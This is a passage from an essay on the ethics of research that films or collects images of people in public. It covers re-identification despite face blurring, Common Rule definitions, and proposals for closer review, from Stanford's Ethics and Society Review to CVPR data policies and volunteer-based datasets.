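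Detectors have improved since then. In the 2024 competition, the best one found 98.8% of the faces while allowing one false detection per photograph. False detections hardly matter here, since they only blur something that isn't a face. But the test set had 57,368 labelled faces, so a 1.2% miss rate would leave about 700 of them unblurred.

Greene, Balas and colleagues (2024) had to blur the bystanders in *The Visual Experience Dataset*, which has more than 240 hours of video from cameras that volunteers wore on their heads. Most of the face detectors they tried did worse on children and on people who weren't white. They chose one that did not, and it found over 99% of faces in typical frames and over 87% in a check of about 3,000 of the hardest cases. Small miss rates add up in video. A bystander in view for ten seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 300 frames, and if the software misses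 the face in 1% of them, about three will show it.

Even if the software blurs every face, a person's body, clothes and way of walking remain visible, and person re-identification software is built to use them. Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (2026), in *ReGenHuman*, blurred only the faces in a standard set of videos, then used a re-identification program to find each person in the untouched originals. The program's first guess was right every time when people wore the same clothes in both, and 86.6% of the time when they had changed clothes. Turning the whole body into coarse blocks barely helped (100% and 84.8%). Painting the person solid black lowered the figures to 7.6% and 17.4%, but removed most of what makes the video worth keeping.

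Chen, Thaqi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Video Anonymization*, found the same with a more sophisticated method that replaces each face with an artificial one. A face-recognition program's score fell from 98.4% to 22.4%, but a program that looks at the whole body scored 95% before and 97.5% after. The test made identification easy, with at most 50 people to choose from and each person in the same outfit throughout. In harder footage from a Vienna museum, the whole-body program scored only 29.4%, but again the new faces made no difference to it.

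Both teams propose replacing the entire person with a computer-generated one who makes the same movements, and this works far better. Because the method deliberately keeps the movements, people can still sometimes be recognised by their gait. In Chen and colleagues' test, a gait-recognition program picked the right person 42.6% of the time, down from 83%. *StablePrivacy* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger benchmark, where replacing the body cut gait matching by about half, from 24.7% to 13%.

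Software can also infer much about the groups a person belongs to after their face has been blurred or swapped. Chen and colleagues asked a small multimodal model, a program that takes both pictures and text, to label people's gender, age group, hair and clothing colours. After the face swap, the labels stayed the same in 77% of cases in the museum and 85% in the other videos, compared with the 48% and 45% expected by chance. The labels are guesses and may be wrong. But someone who wants to know whether the crowd at a protest was mostly young men doesn't need names, and the Common Rule's test of identifiability covers only names.

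Face-blurred footage does not necessarily count as identified. Re-identification links one picture of a person to another, and it yields a name only if one of the pictures already has one. That condition is easy to meet on a campus, because a student who posted a photograph of herself that morning has supplied her outfit, the date and her name. An office deciding whether a researcher could "readily" find out who someone is should give blurring some weight, but should not treat it as decisive.

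### The duty to look again at "identifiable"

The people who revised the Common Rule expected this sort of problem. The agencies promised to re-examine the term "identifiable" after one year and then at least every four years, and the rule requires them to consult experts when they do, including experts in data matching and re-identification. The revised rule took effect in January 2019, so the first review was due by early 2020 and the next by early 2024. The agencies can change their interpretation through guidance, without rewriting the regulation, and the rule sets no penalty for missing a review date.

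Based on the evidence above, face recognition and body matching could reasonably go on the list of identifying techniques that the agencies have promised. Listing them would have a limited effect, because the agencies hold that a technique counts only once a researcher applies it, and because review offices rarely consider whether people can be identified in pictures taken on a public path.

If the agencies said that clothing, build and gait can identify a person, the change would affect research where the privacy test is already met. For example, a university may treat video of a preschool classroom as non-identifiable once it has blurred the children's faces. Researchers who wanted to match the children by those other features would then have to return to the board first.

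## Should universities review such projects more closely?

The Common Rule sets a minimum, and any university may review more research than it requires. Closer review here means that someone other than the researcher examines a plan to film people or collect their pictures, even where an ethics office would now call the project exempt or find that it involves no human subjects. Most of the arguments for and against closer review apply much better to some image projects than to others.

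### Being seen and being kept on file

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (1998), in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park at the time of the crime. Hundreds of people saw him, but he admits this isn't exactly an alibi because none of them noticed him. Most people rely on this kind of anonymity whenever they go out. Nissenbaum imagines a man whom one stranger sees in chinos and loafers and another sees buying three cases of wine. A third overhears him discussing his son's schoolwork, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each stranger learns little, but anyone with a database linking the four scenes would know a good deal about him and could keep that information for decades.

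Nissenbaum argues that every setting has norms about what information suits it and where that information may go. Keeping to those norms maintains what she calls "contextual integrity". Moving information out of its setting can violate privacy even if the information was never secret. In a later article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she applied the idea to public surveillance and concluded that it violates a right to privacy. On a campus, students expect to see one another on the path, but a file that strangers can download, with a box around each face and a number for each person, fits no norm that someone walking to class would recognise.

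Nissenbaum calls the usual reply the "knock-down" argument. Someone who walks downtown in a red sweater can't ask others to look away, forget it or keep quiet about it, so stopping others from recording it would restrict their freedom. This is convincing when one observer notices one person's sweater, but much less so for a project that filmed the same pavement on 20 days and kept images of everyone recorded, which no bystander could do from memory.

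A harder problem for supporters of review is that contextual integrity doesn't always give an answer. Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, cites critics who say that careful people could apply it to the same facts and disagree. Diamantis also worries about how it would work in court. Under the theory, a flow of information that breaks a setting's norms may still be acceptable if it serves the setting's purposes, and large companies can afford to argue that theirs does. Something similar could happen at an ethics board. Research is one of a university's purposes, so a professor can argue that filming students for research suits a campus, and the students aren't there to disagree.

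For that reason, the theory is a poor basis for forbidding a project but a better one for having someone review it. Whether a use fits its setting is a matter of judgement, and at present the researcher who wants the pictures often makes that judgement.

### When the data is already public

Researchers who download pictures can also argue that anyone could already see them. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) examines this defence in a project that used Facebook profiles instead of images. In September 2008, sociologists from Harvard and UCLA released data from the profiles of all 1,640 first-year students at an unnamed college. When critics objected, Jason Kaufman, who led the project, asked whether a researcher taking notes in a public square would need everyone's consent.

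Zimmer thinks the comparison with watching people in a square is false. An observer there sees whoever happens to be present, can't watch everyone at once, and has to guess at people's ages and backgrounds. The sociologists worked from a list of names that the college had supplied and returned to the students' profiles every year for four years. They recorded students' politics, sexual interests, home states and friendships. They also used research assistants with accounts at the same college, who could probably see profiles that students had closed to outsiders.

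The team had removed the students' names. Within days, Zimmer identified the college as Harvard without opening the dataset, using the free guide to its contents and the team's public remarks. The list of majors was decisive because only Harvard offered that combination. The class had just one student from each of five states, including Wyoming and Delaware, so a determined reader could probably have identified individual students, though Zimmer did not try. The team suspended access about two weeks after the release.

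A defender could say that nobody was harmed, and Kaufman asked what hackers would want with the information. Zimmer answers that taking people's details from where they chose to put them and collecting them for strangers offends their dignity, whether or not anyone is harmed. Readers who think only harm matters won't accept this, and the argument about public data depends partly on that disagreement.

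The comparison with a public square is weak for campus cameras too, because the one in Colorado Springs recorded a known population at the times when its members changed classes. But it recorded far less about each person than the Facebook project did, and a single afternoon of street photography records even less. The defence is therefore still somewhat persuasive for small collections without labels.

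### Harm from later uses

Metcalf and Crawford (2016), in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?*, argue that American rules base risk on the kind of data and how researchers got it, not on what people do with it afterwards. They cite a file of 173 million taxi rides that New York City released in 2013. The city had disguised the drivers' numbers badly, so outsiders could work out what a driver earned. Although each ride looked harmless on its own, others used the file to guess which drivers were devout Muslims, from who stopped at prayer times, and where strip club visitors probably lived.

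Metcalf and Crawford criticised a 2015 draft of the revised Common Rule that would have excluded most research on public datasets. The final rule instead exempts much of this research, but a university ethics office still doesn't have to ask what else the data could reveal. Their complaint is slightly too strong for the exemption covering observation, because one of its alternative conditions concerns whether disclosure could damage someone's job or reputation. But that condition suits an accidental leak better than a deliberate release, after which strangers can relabel the files and combine them with others.

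Opponents can reply that no committee can predict what strangers will do with a file. Evidence of harm to particular people is also thin. Published accounts of the best-known camera projects describe distress and anger, but not a stalker or an employer who used the pictures to trace someone. People in the pictures would seldom be able to tell if this had happened, however.

A reviewer can see that a plan puts recognisable faces on an open website, with the date and time attached, without predicting particular uses of the images. Review before release could catch that problem, though it would miss uses that nobody had imagined.

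### Students and their own university

The sociologists who collected the Facebook profiles had permission from Facebook and from the college, which also gave them its housing records. Harvard's ethics committee approved the plan, and nobody contacted the students. Similarly, in Harvard's lecture-hall study, lecturers could have their courses' figures deleted, but the students in the pictures could not.

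Students depend on their university for grades and often for housing, and they can't easily avoid campus paths. But unlike other people pictured in public, such as the customers in the San Francisco café, they have a campus newspaper and professors who will sometimes take their side, as Harry Lewis did at Harvard.

The argument from power gives a clearer reason to tell students about filming than to send the project to a board, because the board belongs to the same university. The board must include at least one member without ties to the institution, but that is a modest safeguard when the university's vice provost is running the study.

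### Harm to groups

A study can hurt people without identifying any of them. Many researchers were angry about academic studies of the faces of Uighurs, according to a *Nature* editorial reproduced in The Living Library's *Facial-recognition research needs an ethical reckoning*. China's government has detained members of this minority on a mass scale, and software that could pick Uighurs out of a crowd would endanger them even if it didn't identify anyone by name. Metcalf and Crawford complain that the regulations count only harm to individuals.

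But research that sorts people by group can also protect them. In April 2026, researchers at three universities reported that thousands of police body-camera recordings contained evidence of unreported stops and of racial disparities in how officers treated people (University of Michigan, *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities*, 2026). Nobody could find such disparities without recording race. Metcalf and Crawford recall a similar, older worry that requiring everyone's consent would block a study of landlords who discriminate.

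So a reviewer would have to ask who will use the result and against whom, and the answer will often be uncertain. Ordinary boards are poorly suited to this because they weigh risks to a study's subjects, and the long-range effects clause bars them from considering what others do with the knowledge. The argument about groups identifies a real gap, but sending more image projects to boards as they now work would not fill it.

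### Photography, the law and free speech

Albert Gidari, consulting director of privacy at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argued against restrictions on legal grounds. He told The Stanford Daily in 2020 that a person in a public place has no privacy there to invade, and that sharing a photograph of what one has seen is speech, which the First Amendment protects. He called face recognition "simply a mathematical representation of the image". On this view, a photographer who may take a picture, colour it and sell it may also turn it into data.

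Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, agreed that he knew of no law against what the Stanford team had done with the café footage, but said this did not make it ethically correct.

Gidari's position has limits even as a legal argument. He wrote that people filmed in public in California have few remedies when the filming is "not hidden or surreptitious", but the Colorado camera was hidden. He also cited a 2013 court ruling that may allow people to sue over unauthorised use of their identity even when the user makes no money from it. He drew his principle from Louis Brandeis's 1890 article on privacy, but that article also criticised newspapers for circulating portraits of private people without permission.

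Interviews are speech too, so the speech argument would also exempt them from review, yet professors already submit interview studies to their review offices. The First Amendment restrains government, so a private university such as Stanford can set conditions on its own researchers without breaching it. Public universities have less freedom because they are part of the state. A ban on their professors publishing photographs of crowds would be open to challenge, but requiring them to describe a dataset to a colleague before releasing it looks much safer.

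### Slow boards and academic freedom

Scholars outside medicine have complained about ethics review since the first drafts of the Common Rule. According to Metcalf and Crawford, critics say that boards hold interviews to standards meant for medical experiments, decide similar cases differently, and cause expensive delays. In one notorious case, researchers showed that making doctors follow a simple checklist when inserting catheters in intensive care had saved 1,500 lives in 18 months. The team then faced penalties because it had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner.

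The American Association of University Professors proposed in 2006 that studies that only survey, interview or observe autonomous adults in public places should be exempt from ethics review without a board having to confirm it. The historian Zachary Schrag and the law professor Carl Schneider later wrote books against the review system, and Schneider argued that it does more harm than good.

Critics can fairly call review inconsistent, since two offices can read the federal definitions carefully and still classify the same window-camera project differently. Delay is mainly an objection to sending every project to a full board, which takes far longer than the lighter checks.

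Academic freedom is the more serious objection. A committee that refused face recognition research because its members disliked surveillance would be choosing professors' topics for them, and the next committee might dislike research on policing or abortion. A committee can ask how long a professor will keep images of strangers' faces, and who else will get them, without judging the topic. In practice, though, a board with the power to refuse can use small questions to wear down a project it dislikes, so this approach protects researchers only if the questions stay narrow. The professors' association's proposal makes most sense for people who can protect themselves by declining to answer, which someone filmed from 150 metres away has no chance to do.

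### Do boards know enough?

Michelle Meyer told The Atlantic that review boards were not designed to judge what happens to data after a study. Metcalf and Crawford describe "mutual confusion" where boards have dealt with data science. Zimmer was unable to find out whether Harvard's committee had realised that research assistants with inside access could see more of a profile than the public could.

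The researchers were no better prepared than the boards, though. Kaufman told critics that his team were "sociologists, not technologists", and that they had not consulted privacy experts. Karl Ricanek, whose team built the Wilmington dataset, said he hadn't thought about what exposure would mean for the transgender people in it. A board can at least invite an outside expert, so its lack of knowledge is easier to fix than that of a researcher who decides alone.

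Researchers in face recognition, computer vision and AI were divided when *Nature* surveyed 480 of them in 2020. According to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*, 193 of them (40%) thought that researchers should get specific informed consent from the people pictured, while others thought that following the image's licence was enough. Just under half thought that face recognition research should require approval from an ethics board, and about a quarter said that it depended on the project. Far fewer were confident that boards could review it well. About a quarter accepted studies of vulnerable groups as long as people consented, but 71% thought such studies were or might be unethical. More than half wanted more training in ethics, and only about a quarter of those had received any.

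Two thirds of the respondents worked in Europe or North America, and the survey took place soon after universities and companies had withdrawn several well-known datasets. The figures are six years old and reflect opinion at that time better than opinion today. Still, they are evidence that people in the field want closer review too, not only outsiders.

Evidence about the public's views is less direct. Katsanis, Claes and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of U.S. public perspectives on facial recognition technology*, asked Americans about face images in health care and research, but a patient who sits for a photograph is in a different position from a passer-by. On everyday data, Nissenbaum cites the roughly 30,000 letters of protest that in 1991 led Lotus, a software company, to cancel a CD-ROM of information about 120 million Americans. She treats widespread protest as a sign that something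 may be morally wrong and a reason to find out what. The complaints from students at Harvard and parents in Washington State deserve about the same weight.

### Companies would carry on

Stricter rules for professors would leave companies free to collect the same pictures. Metcalf and Crawford describe how academics who work with a company can share that freedom. Facebook altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study their emotions, and a Cornell researcher helped publish the results. Cornell's ethics board cleared his part because the data already existed, and Facebook had no duty to ask any board about collecting it. On this evidence, tightening the rules only for data that professors collect themselves would encourage more partnerships of this kind.

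Universities do, however, supply companies with pictures. Chinese surveillance firms used Duke's footage, and academic licences did little to stop commercial use of other datasets. The face dataset MegaFace was built from Flickr photographs, 69% of which carried licences that forbade commercial use. Companies obtained the dataset anyway, as a Cornell team reported in *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020). Closer review at universities would cut off part of that supply.

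Closer review could also make it harder for outsiders to check what companies sell, because anyone can use a shared set of pictures to test a company's claims about its product. Universities would lose that benefit if they gave up such sets altogether. But a university owes its own students some care regardless of what companies do, and medical schools have never been excused from review on the grounds that some companies go unreviewed.

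### What useful work would lose

Dobler, Vani and Dam (2019), in *Patterns of Urban Foot Traffic Dynamics*, studied when New Yorkers walk, using images that the city makes public from about 700 traffic cameras. Their program went from camera to camera, downloading one image, counting the people in it and discarding it, and returned to each camera after about 80 seconds. It detected only 43% of pedestrians, but its count rose and fell with the true number, so it could show when the pavements were busy. On weekdays in Manhattan, they were busiest around 9 a.m., at lunchtime and at 5 p.m. Planners could use such patterns to manage transport or prepare for emergencies, and unusual counts can reveal an event or a disruption.

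Researchers at Columbia University used more than 900 of New York City's cameras to follow vehicle traffic before and after the city introduced a congestion charge in January 2025 (*A Vision-Based Analysis of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, 2026).

A reviewer would have found little to object to in either project. The images are 352 by 240 pixels, too coarse to show a recognisable face. Dobler and colleagues kept about one image in 1,000 for checks, used a detector that could not match one sighting of a person with another, and published only totals that were more than two years old. A reviewer might have asked about the 3,918 images they labelled by hand to train the software, but a short answer would have been enough.

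Police body cameras are a harder case, because their footage is both more useful and more intrusive. *EgoPolice* (Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues, 2026) uses publicly available recordings to test whether AI models can tell what officers are doing. The test contains 185 hours of video from police departments in three states and the District of Columbia, according to Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. Thirty-three students marked whether an officer ran, drew a weapon, handcuffed someone or gave medical help.

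The best of the 12 models was right about 77% of the time on one-minute clips, and the worst 11%. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 4.1, so newer ones may do better. The result matters because departments record far more than anyone can watch, and most delete footage after 90 days unless an investigation needs it. Software that reliably found the moments worth watching would help people hold the police to account, and software that missed a quarter of them could give false comfort. (The team did not test the specialised products that some departments already use.)

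Some of the people in those videos were being arrested or treated for injuries by officers. The footage is public because police departments released it, but the people in it may not have agreed to that. If a board had required consent from every civilian in the 185 hours of video, the study would not have happened.

The objection is therefore a strong one to a general consent requirement but a weaker one to review, since a board can review a project and waive consent. The federal advisory committee expected boards to do this for most AI research. Even then, a reviewer could have asked whether the students needed to hear names and addresses, or whether the released clips had to show civilians' faces when the labels were about the officers.

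### Duke had review, and the images spread anyway

The strongest evidence against closer review comes from a Duke project that received it. The university's ethics board had approved a stricter plan than the one Carlo Tomasi's team carried out, and Tomasi later acknowledged that he had not consulted the board at critical points. Harvard's committee had also approved the Facebook project, with terms of use that forbade identifying anyone, but Zimmer identified the college within days.

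At Harvard, the committee approved a plan that protected the students less well than its members presumably believed, another example of the expertise problem. At Duke, the plan was reasonable, but nobody checked that the team had followed it. Boards normally rely on researchers to report changes, so a researcher who misunderstands the conditions can break them unnoticed for years. Tomasi said he had "genuinely thought" he was following the guidelines.

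Even if the Duke team had kept to the plan, people who received the footage could have passed on copies. The Cornell team studied 14 well-known datasets of people, 11 of them withdrawn by their makers, and concluded that terms of use are unenforceable once third parties have the files. Meyer also pointed out that sharing data is not itself research, which leaves boards with uncertain authority over what happens after publication.

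The approved conditions gave Duke a standard by which to judge the team. This helped with accountability, but it came late and did not get the pictures back, so supporters of review can't say that approval at the start is enough.

### The cleared projects under review

Harvard, NIST, Colorado Springs, Stanford and Wilmington all went ahead with their projects without a full ethics review on record. A full review would have required a board to weigh the risks and decide whether the researchers needed consent from the people pictured. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. Where appropriate, the researchers should tell people about the study afterwards.

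A Harvard ethics board would probably have waived consent for the lecture-hall cameras, because students may attend more often if they know they are being counted. The researchers could have told them in a single email at the end of the study, before anyone complained.

Review would have changed least at NIST, where the staff already worked on the Michigan police pictures behind locked doors. A board might have worried about fairness, since people have little choice about being photographed by the police, but it could have added few practical safeguards.

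Stanford's privacy standards suggest what a reviewer could have asked of the café project. Under them, researchers should collect only the data they need, explain beforehand how they will use it, give people a choice where practical, and let them see, correct or delete data about themselves. A sign beside the till and an address for complaints might have done much to meet these standards. The software only had to find heads, so the team could perhaps have blurred the few clear faces before releasing the footage, though this would have made it somewhat less useful for training.

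Closer review would have required Boult to defend the secrecy of the Colorado Springs camera. A board could have accepted his scientific reason, that people's faces change when they know they are being filmed, and still asked him to notify students once filming ended, while most of them were on campus and able to object. It might also have asked why researchers at Maryland had been able to do their work with permission. A board probably would not have thought to ask about the times stored in the image files. Boult's laboratory knew far more about digital images than any board, and it still released the files with the times in them.

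Closer review would probably have made the greatest difference at Wilmington. Its dataset showed only 38 people, and the team could have written to them through their YouTube accounts, so it would have been hard to argue that asking for consent was impracticable. Some would surely have refused, leaving a smaller dataset or none. That would have hindered research into a way of deceiving border checks that no terrorist is known to have tried.

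## What forms could closer review take, and what is known about each?

A university can send any project to its ethics board, but other bodies could also review plans to film strangers, at different points in a project, and some already do. The main options differ in who decides, what triggers a review, what resources it requires and what track record it has.

| Form | Who decides | What triggers it | Main cost | Record |
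|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus rule | A university office | Research on the university's own students | Some staff time | Harvard adopted one in 2014; effect not measured |
| Second panel for harm to society | Professors from several fields | A grant application | Two reviewers per proposal, more for hard cases | Over 160 proposals at Stanford by late 2024 |
| Review by project stage | The existing ethics board | Human subjects research that involves AI | Repeat submissions | 21 or more institutions use some version |
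| Condition on publication | Volunteer reviewers and conference chairs | Submission of a paper | A paragraph of explanation | Routine in computer vision; effect not measured |
| Filming only volunteers | The people filmed | The researcher's choice or a funder's demand | Recruitment, equipment, staff | Several large datasets |
| Change to the Common Rule | Federal departments | Any project the rule covers | Years of rule-making | The last revision took from 2011 to 2019 |

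### Rules a campus can write for itself

A campus rule is the quickest form to adopt because a university needs no outside permission. Harvard changed its procedures as soon as its use of cameras in lecture halls became news. In November 2014 Peter Bol, the vice provost whose initiative had run the camera study, announced a new step for internal studies of undergraduates. If the review board found that such a study was not human subjects research, it would automatically refer the study to the office of the dean of undergraduate education, The Harvard Crimson reported. Bol called the lack of such a step "a gap in procedures".

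Harvard's referral has a well-chosen trigger because it begins when the office finds no human subjects. Most extra scrutiny begins only once an office has found them, so it misses the projects that cause the most complaints. A professor who pointed a window camera at Harvard undergraduates on a path would have to deal with a dean, even if everyone agreed that the path was public.

A May 2015 memorandum from Harvard's committee on electronic privacy describes a broader form of review. According to Harvard Magazine, the committee understood that any protocol for research on Harvard students would now get greater scrutiny, with an assistant dean as liaison to the ethics board. The committee was reporting changes made by others, so the exact rule is uncertain. The committee also described a new body, with a faculty advisory committee, to oversee research on learning. That body is part of the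 vice provost's office, which ran the camera study, but it has to work with officials from the schools concerned.

A dean's office would probably have asked why nobody had told the students, but it would have been less likely to ask what data the image files contained. The referral also covers only students, so it would not help a cleaner who walks past the same window or anyone on the street outside. The published accounts date from the first six months, which is too early to show whether the dean's office has changed a study.

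Newer campus guidance on AI does less to protect passers-by. UCCS's *Guidance for Human Subjects Research Using AI* (2026), dated 8 June, covers when to tell participants that a study uses AI, what to tell them, and which tools the university supports. Researchers should tell participants if their data will train future models, which would be a demanding rule for a face dataset. But the people who walked past Boult's camera were never participants in that sense, and nothing in the guidance concerns images of people in public. At Northeastern University in Boston, researchers who use AI in human subjects research now fill in an extra form about problems such as bias. Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) is meant to give boards better information at the start, and the university stresses that it does not change what it expects of a review. Both universities treat AI as a tool that researchers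 use on participants, which leaves out strangers whose faces train the AI.

### A second panel for harm to society

Stanford's ethics board, like many others, does not treat research on an algorithm as human subjects research. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe a separate panel they set up to examine what this leaves out. The panel, called the Ethics and Society Review (ESR), considers risks to societies and to groups within them. It had no legal power, so its founders arranged for the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which runs grant competitions, to withhold grant money until a project has been through the panel.

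The process has five steps:

1. Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and passes on only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from its broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and give a private score for how worried they are, from 1 to 5.
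4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which teams must respond. The chairs handle the correspondence, so that reviewers can criticise colleagues anonymously.
5. The panel recommends for or against funding, and HAI makes the final decision.

The founders added the part about principles and design after early applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely.

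One team developing noninvasive ways to sense stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology, but promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel pressed them twice, the researchers agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. That commitment is real but modest, and it would not bind a company that copied the method.

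The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. It asked all six large projects and 10 of the 35 small ones to respond, and it eventually supported all 41. This may mean that the panel is good at improving projects or that it is weak, and the survey results suggest some of both. Lead researchers on 23 of the 35 small projects answered the survey, and 58% of them said that the process had influenced their design. But in interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a specific change they had made, one of whom had rethought the project's central question. Six others expected an influence later. All the survey respondents would submit to the panel again, but 37% of those it had not asked to respond would do so only if required.

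Bernstein and colleagues evaluated a panel they had designed themselves, although outside colleagues did the interviews. Some applicants had also chosen this grant because of the ethics process. The figures are good evidence that researchers will tolerate such a panel, but weaker evidence that it changes research.

Bernstein and colleagues sorted the concerns that came up in the 35 small proposals into themes. The theme most relevant to pictures of strangers was the use of public data whose creators don't know what researchers are doing with it. No research team raised it, and panel members raised it twice. Consent and data security came up more often, in 14 teams' statements, but the panel's founders regard those as matters for the ordinary ethics board and want to see fewer of them. A study using a window camera could therefore go ahead without either body considering the people in the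 pictures, because the board would find no human subjects and the panel would assume that the board was looking after them.

The panel is still part of the grant competition. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement. In a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the panel had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Reviewers or applicants saw a risk of deliberate misuse in 61% of the projects and of eroded privacy in 45%. According to The Stanford Daily, the panel had also received requests to review projects outside the grant process and had begun to expand into other areas of engineering.

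The submission urged the NSF to ask its own applicants about potential harm. The agency now asks about a project's "broader impacts", but according to the 2021 paper *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, this seldom brings risks to light because funders' wording focuses on public benefit, which gives applicants little incentive to mention anything else. The Stanford group admits that reviewing for harm takes time and expertise, and suggests adding one or two people to existing NSF panels, which may be cheaper than creating a separate process.

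The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme ran something similar on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts* explains that every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics procedure. Applicants filled in a checklist, and in many cases at least two outside experts then screened the proposal. Serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment.

A panel attached to grants would miss research that needs no grant, such as studies of YouTube videos, which anyone can download on an ordinary budget. The Colorado Springs camera had military and intelligence funders, so a review by the funder could have caught it, but only if the funder was worried about long-range face recognition, which it was funding.

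### Review matched to a project's stage

Tamiko Eto, who advises on research compliance at TechInHSR, would keep the work with existing boards but change when they apply the most scrutiny. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes increasing scrutiny as software gets closer to affecting someone's life.

Under staged review, researchers first write down what the system does, for whom, in what setting, and which decisions nobody may base on it. In stage 1, the software learns from data, usually collected earlier for another purpose. The board checks whether the data suit the new purpose, whom they represent and what consent exists, and it stops researchers from claiming that the tool works in practice. In stage 2, people see and rate the software's outputs, but nobody may act on them. In stage 3, the outputs influence real decisions,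 so the board requires ways to override the software, a monitoring plan and a plan for switching it off. A team needs the board's agreement to move up a stage.

Eto and colleagues presented the scheme at more than 28 institutions and conferences between October 2024 and November 2025, and report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it. The University of Washington has based its guidance for AI research largely on an earlier version. The evidence that the scheme works is thin, and consists mostly of thanks from audiences and reports that reviewers feel more confident. Eto and colleagues criticise an earlier set of AI questions, tried in Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, because the pilot measured reviewers' attitudes and not whether participants were safer, but the same criticism applies to their own scheme.

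Staged review also suits diagnostic programs better than pictures of strangers. A diagnostic program does most of its harm when doctors start to rely on it, so light review at the beginning makes sense. Pictures of strangers may do harm as soon as someone takes them, or soon after, when someone posts them. The professor with the window camera could collect a semester's faces and release them publicly without leaving stage 1. At that stage, work on de-identified existing data generally gets exempt or expedited review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*.

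Parts of the scheme could still help. Stage 1 reviewers check where a dataset came from and whether it really hides identities, and a board could hold a team to a written statement that its software will count people and not identify them. But the scheme applies only after someone decides that the project involves human subjects. Adding a stage 0 for collecting and releasing images, whether or not the project involves human subjects, would fix most of the mismatch.

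### Conditions on publication

Conferences can reach researchers whom no American ethics board covers, including those in companies and in other countries. The computer vision conference CVPR has a policy on human data that covers research on images of people in public.

If an ethics board had approved the use of personal data in a paper submitted to CVPR 2026, the authors only had to say so. Otherwise, CVPR expected them to explain how they had obtained the data and whether people had consented, or why consent was not possible. Reviewers can flag serious concerns, which go to an ethics committee that advises the programme chairs. The chairs expect to reject papers on ethical grounds only in exceptional circumstances.

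The first route is weak because authors use "approval" loosely. The organisers of the 2024 Colorado Springs competition, for example, used the word for a collection that was exempt. A volunteer reviewer would have no way to check a statement that a study was approved.

The rules for existing datasets are even looser. CVPR's 2026 reviewer guidelines encourage authors to find out how someone else's public dataset was created, but don't require it, and tell reviewers not to penalise a paper that leaves the subject out. The stated aim is to raise awareness. This fairly puts the burden on whoever builds the dataset, but the many groups who reuse the images never have to find out how they were obtained.

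CVPR's ethics guidelines name the withdrawn DukeMTMC-ReID, a dataset derived from the Duke footage, as one that submissions should not use. Kellenberger's *About Datasets*, a help page for computer vision conferences, allows authors to use a withdrawn dataset if they have no other way to make a fair comparison, but they must justify this in detail. The page also makes it a breach of policy for a reviewer to demand results on a withdrawn dataset. This may be the most useful rule in any of these documents, because the need for comparisons was one of the main reasons researchers kept using the Duke pictures.

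CVPR (2021) added advice on withdrawn datasets to its reviewer guidelines in November of that year. To see whether the advice worked, researchers could repeat Peng and colleagues' count of papers that used the Duke data and compare the years before and after the change. Reviewers following the advice would still miss an unfamiliar derived dataset that nobody has linked to the original.

CVPR has no formal rule on harm to society, but its organisers list surveillance among the effects authors should think about. They ask reviewers to give credit for a serious discussion of such effects, but not to reject a paper for lacking one. ECCV, the field's main European conference, adapted its 2026 ethics guidelines from CVPR's.

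All conference rules also take effect late. Bernstein and colleagues object that by the time a paper is ready, the researchers have long since fixed their data and methods. The delay matters even more for images, since a team may have filmed everyone and shared the files before any reviewer reads the paper.

### Filming people who have agreed

Researchers can avoid most of the problem by filming volunteers. Boult argued that this would not work for his purposes, but the intelligence research agency IARPA has since paid for long-range recognition data from recruited subjects.

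Cornett, Brogan and colleagues describe the first two rounds of filming for IARPA's programme, BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), in *Expanding Accurate Person Recognition to New Altitudes and Ranges*. Staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee recorded about 1,000 people, producing more than 350,000 photographs and 1,300 hours of video. They filmed from up to a kilometre away, more than six times as far as Boult's cameras, and also from drones and small aircraft.

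The volunteers followed a fixed routine. Indoors, they posed for photographs and walked past a ring of security cameras. Outdoors, they stood and walked in a square ten metres across, marked with cones, and spent part of the time pretending to text or make a phone call. Most did everything twice in different clothes, so that software could not recognise them by their outfits. About 440 did only the indoor part, and their images serve as extra faces for the software to reject.

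The ordinary security cameras cost $500 to $10,000 each, and the military-grade ones $100,000 to $1.5 million. Bad weather grounded aircraft, equipment failed and some recordings went missing. A university laboratory could not repeat the whole exercise, but most of the expense came from the extreme distances, not from asking permission.

Recruiting volunteers skewed the sample. The first site was in eastern Tennessee, out of reach of public transport, and volunteers had to come during business hours. The resulting group was disproportionately white, female and over 50. Weekend sessions and a move to central Georgia improved the balance somewhat. A hidden camera in a university window also captures a skewed sample, but it doesn't require anyone to take time off work.

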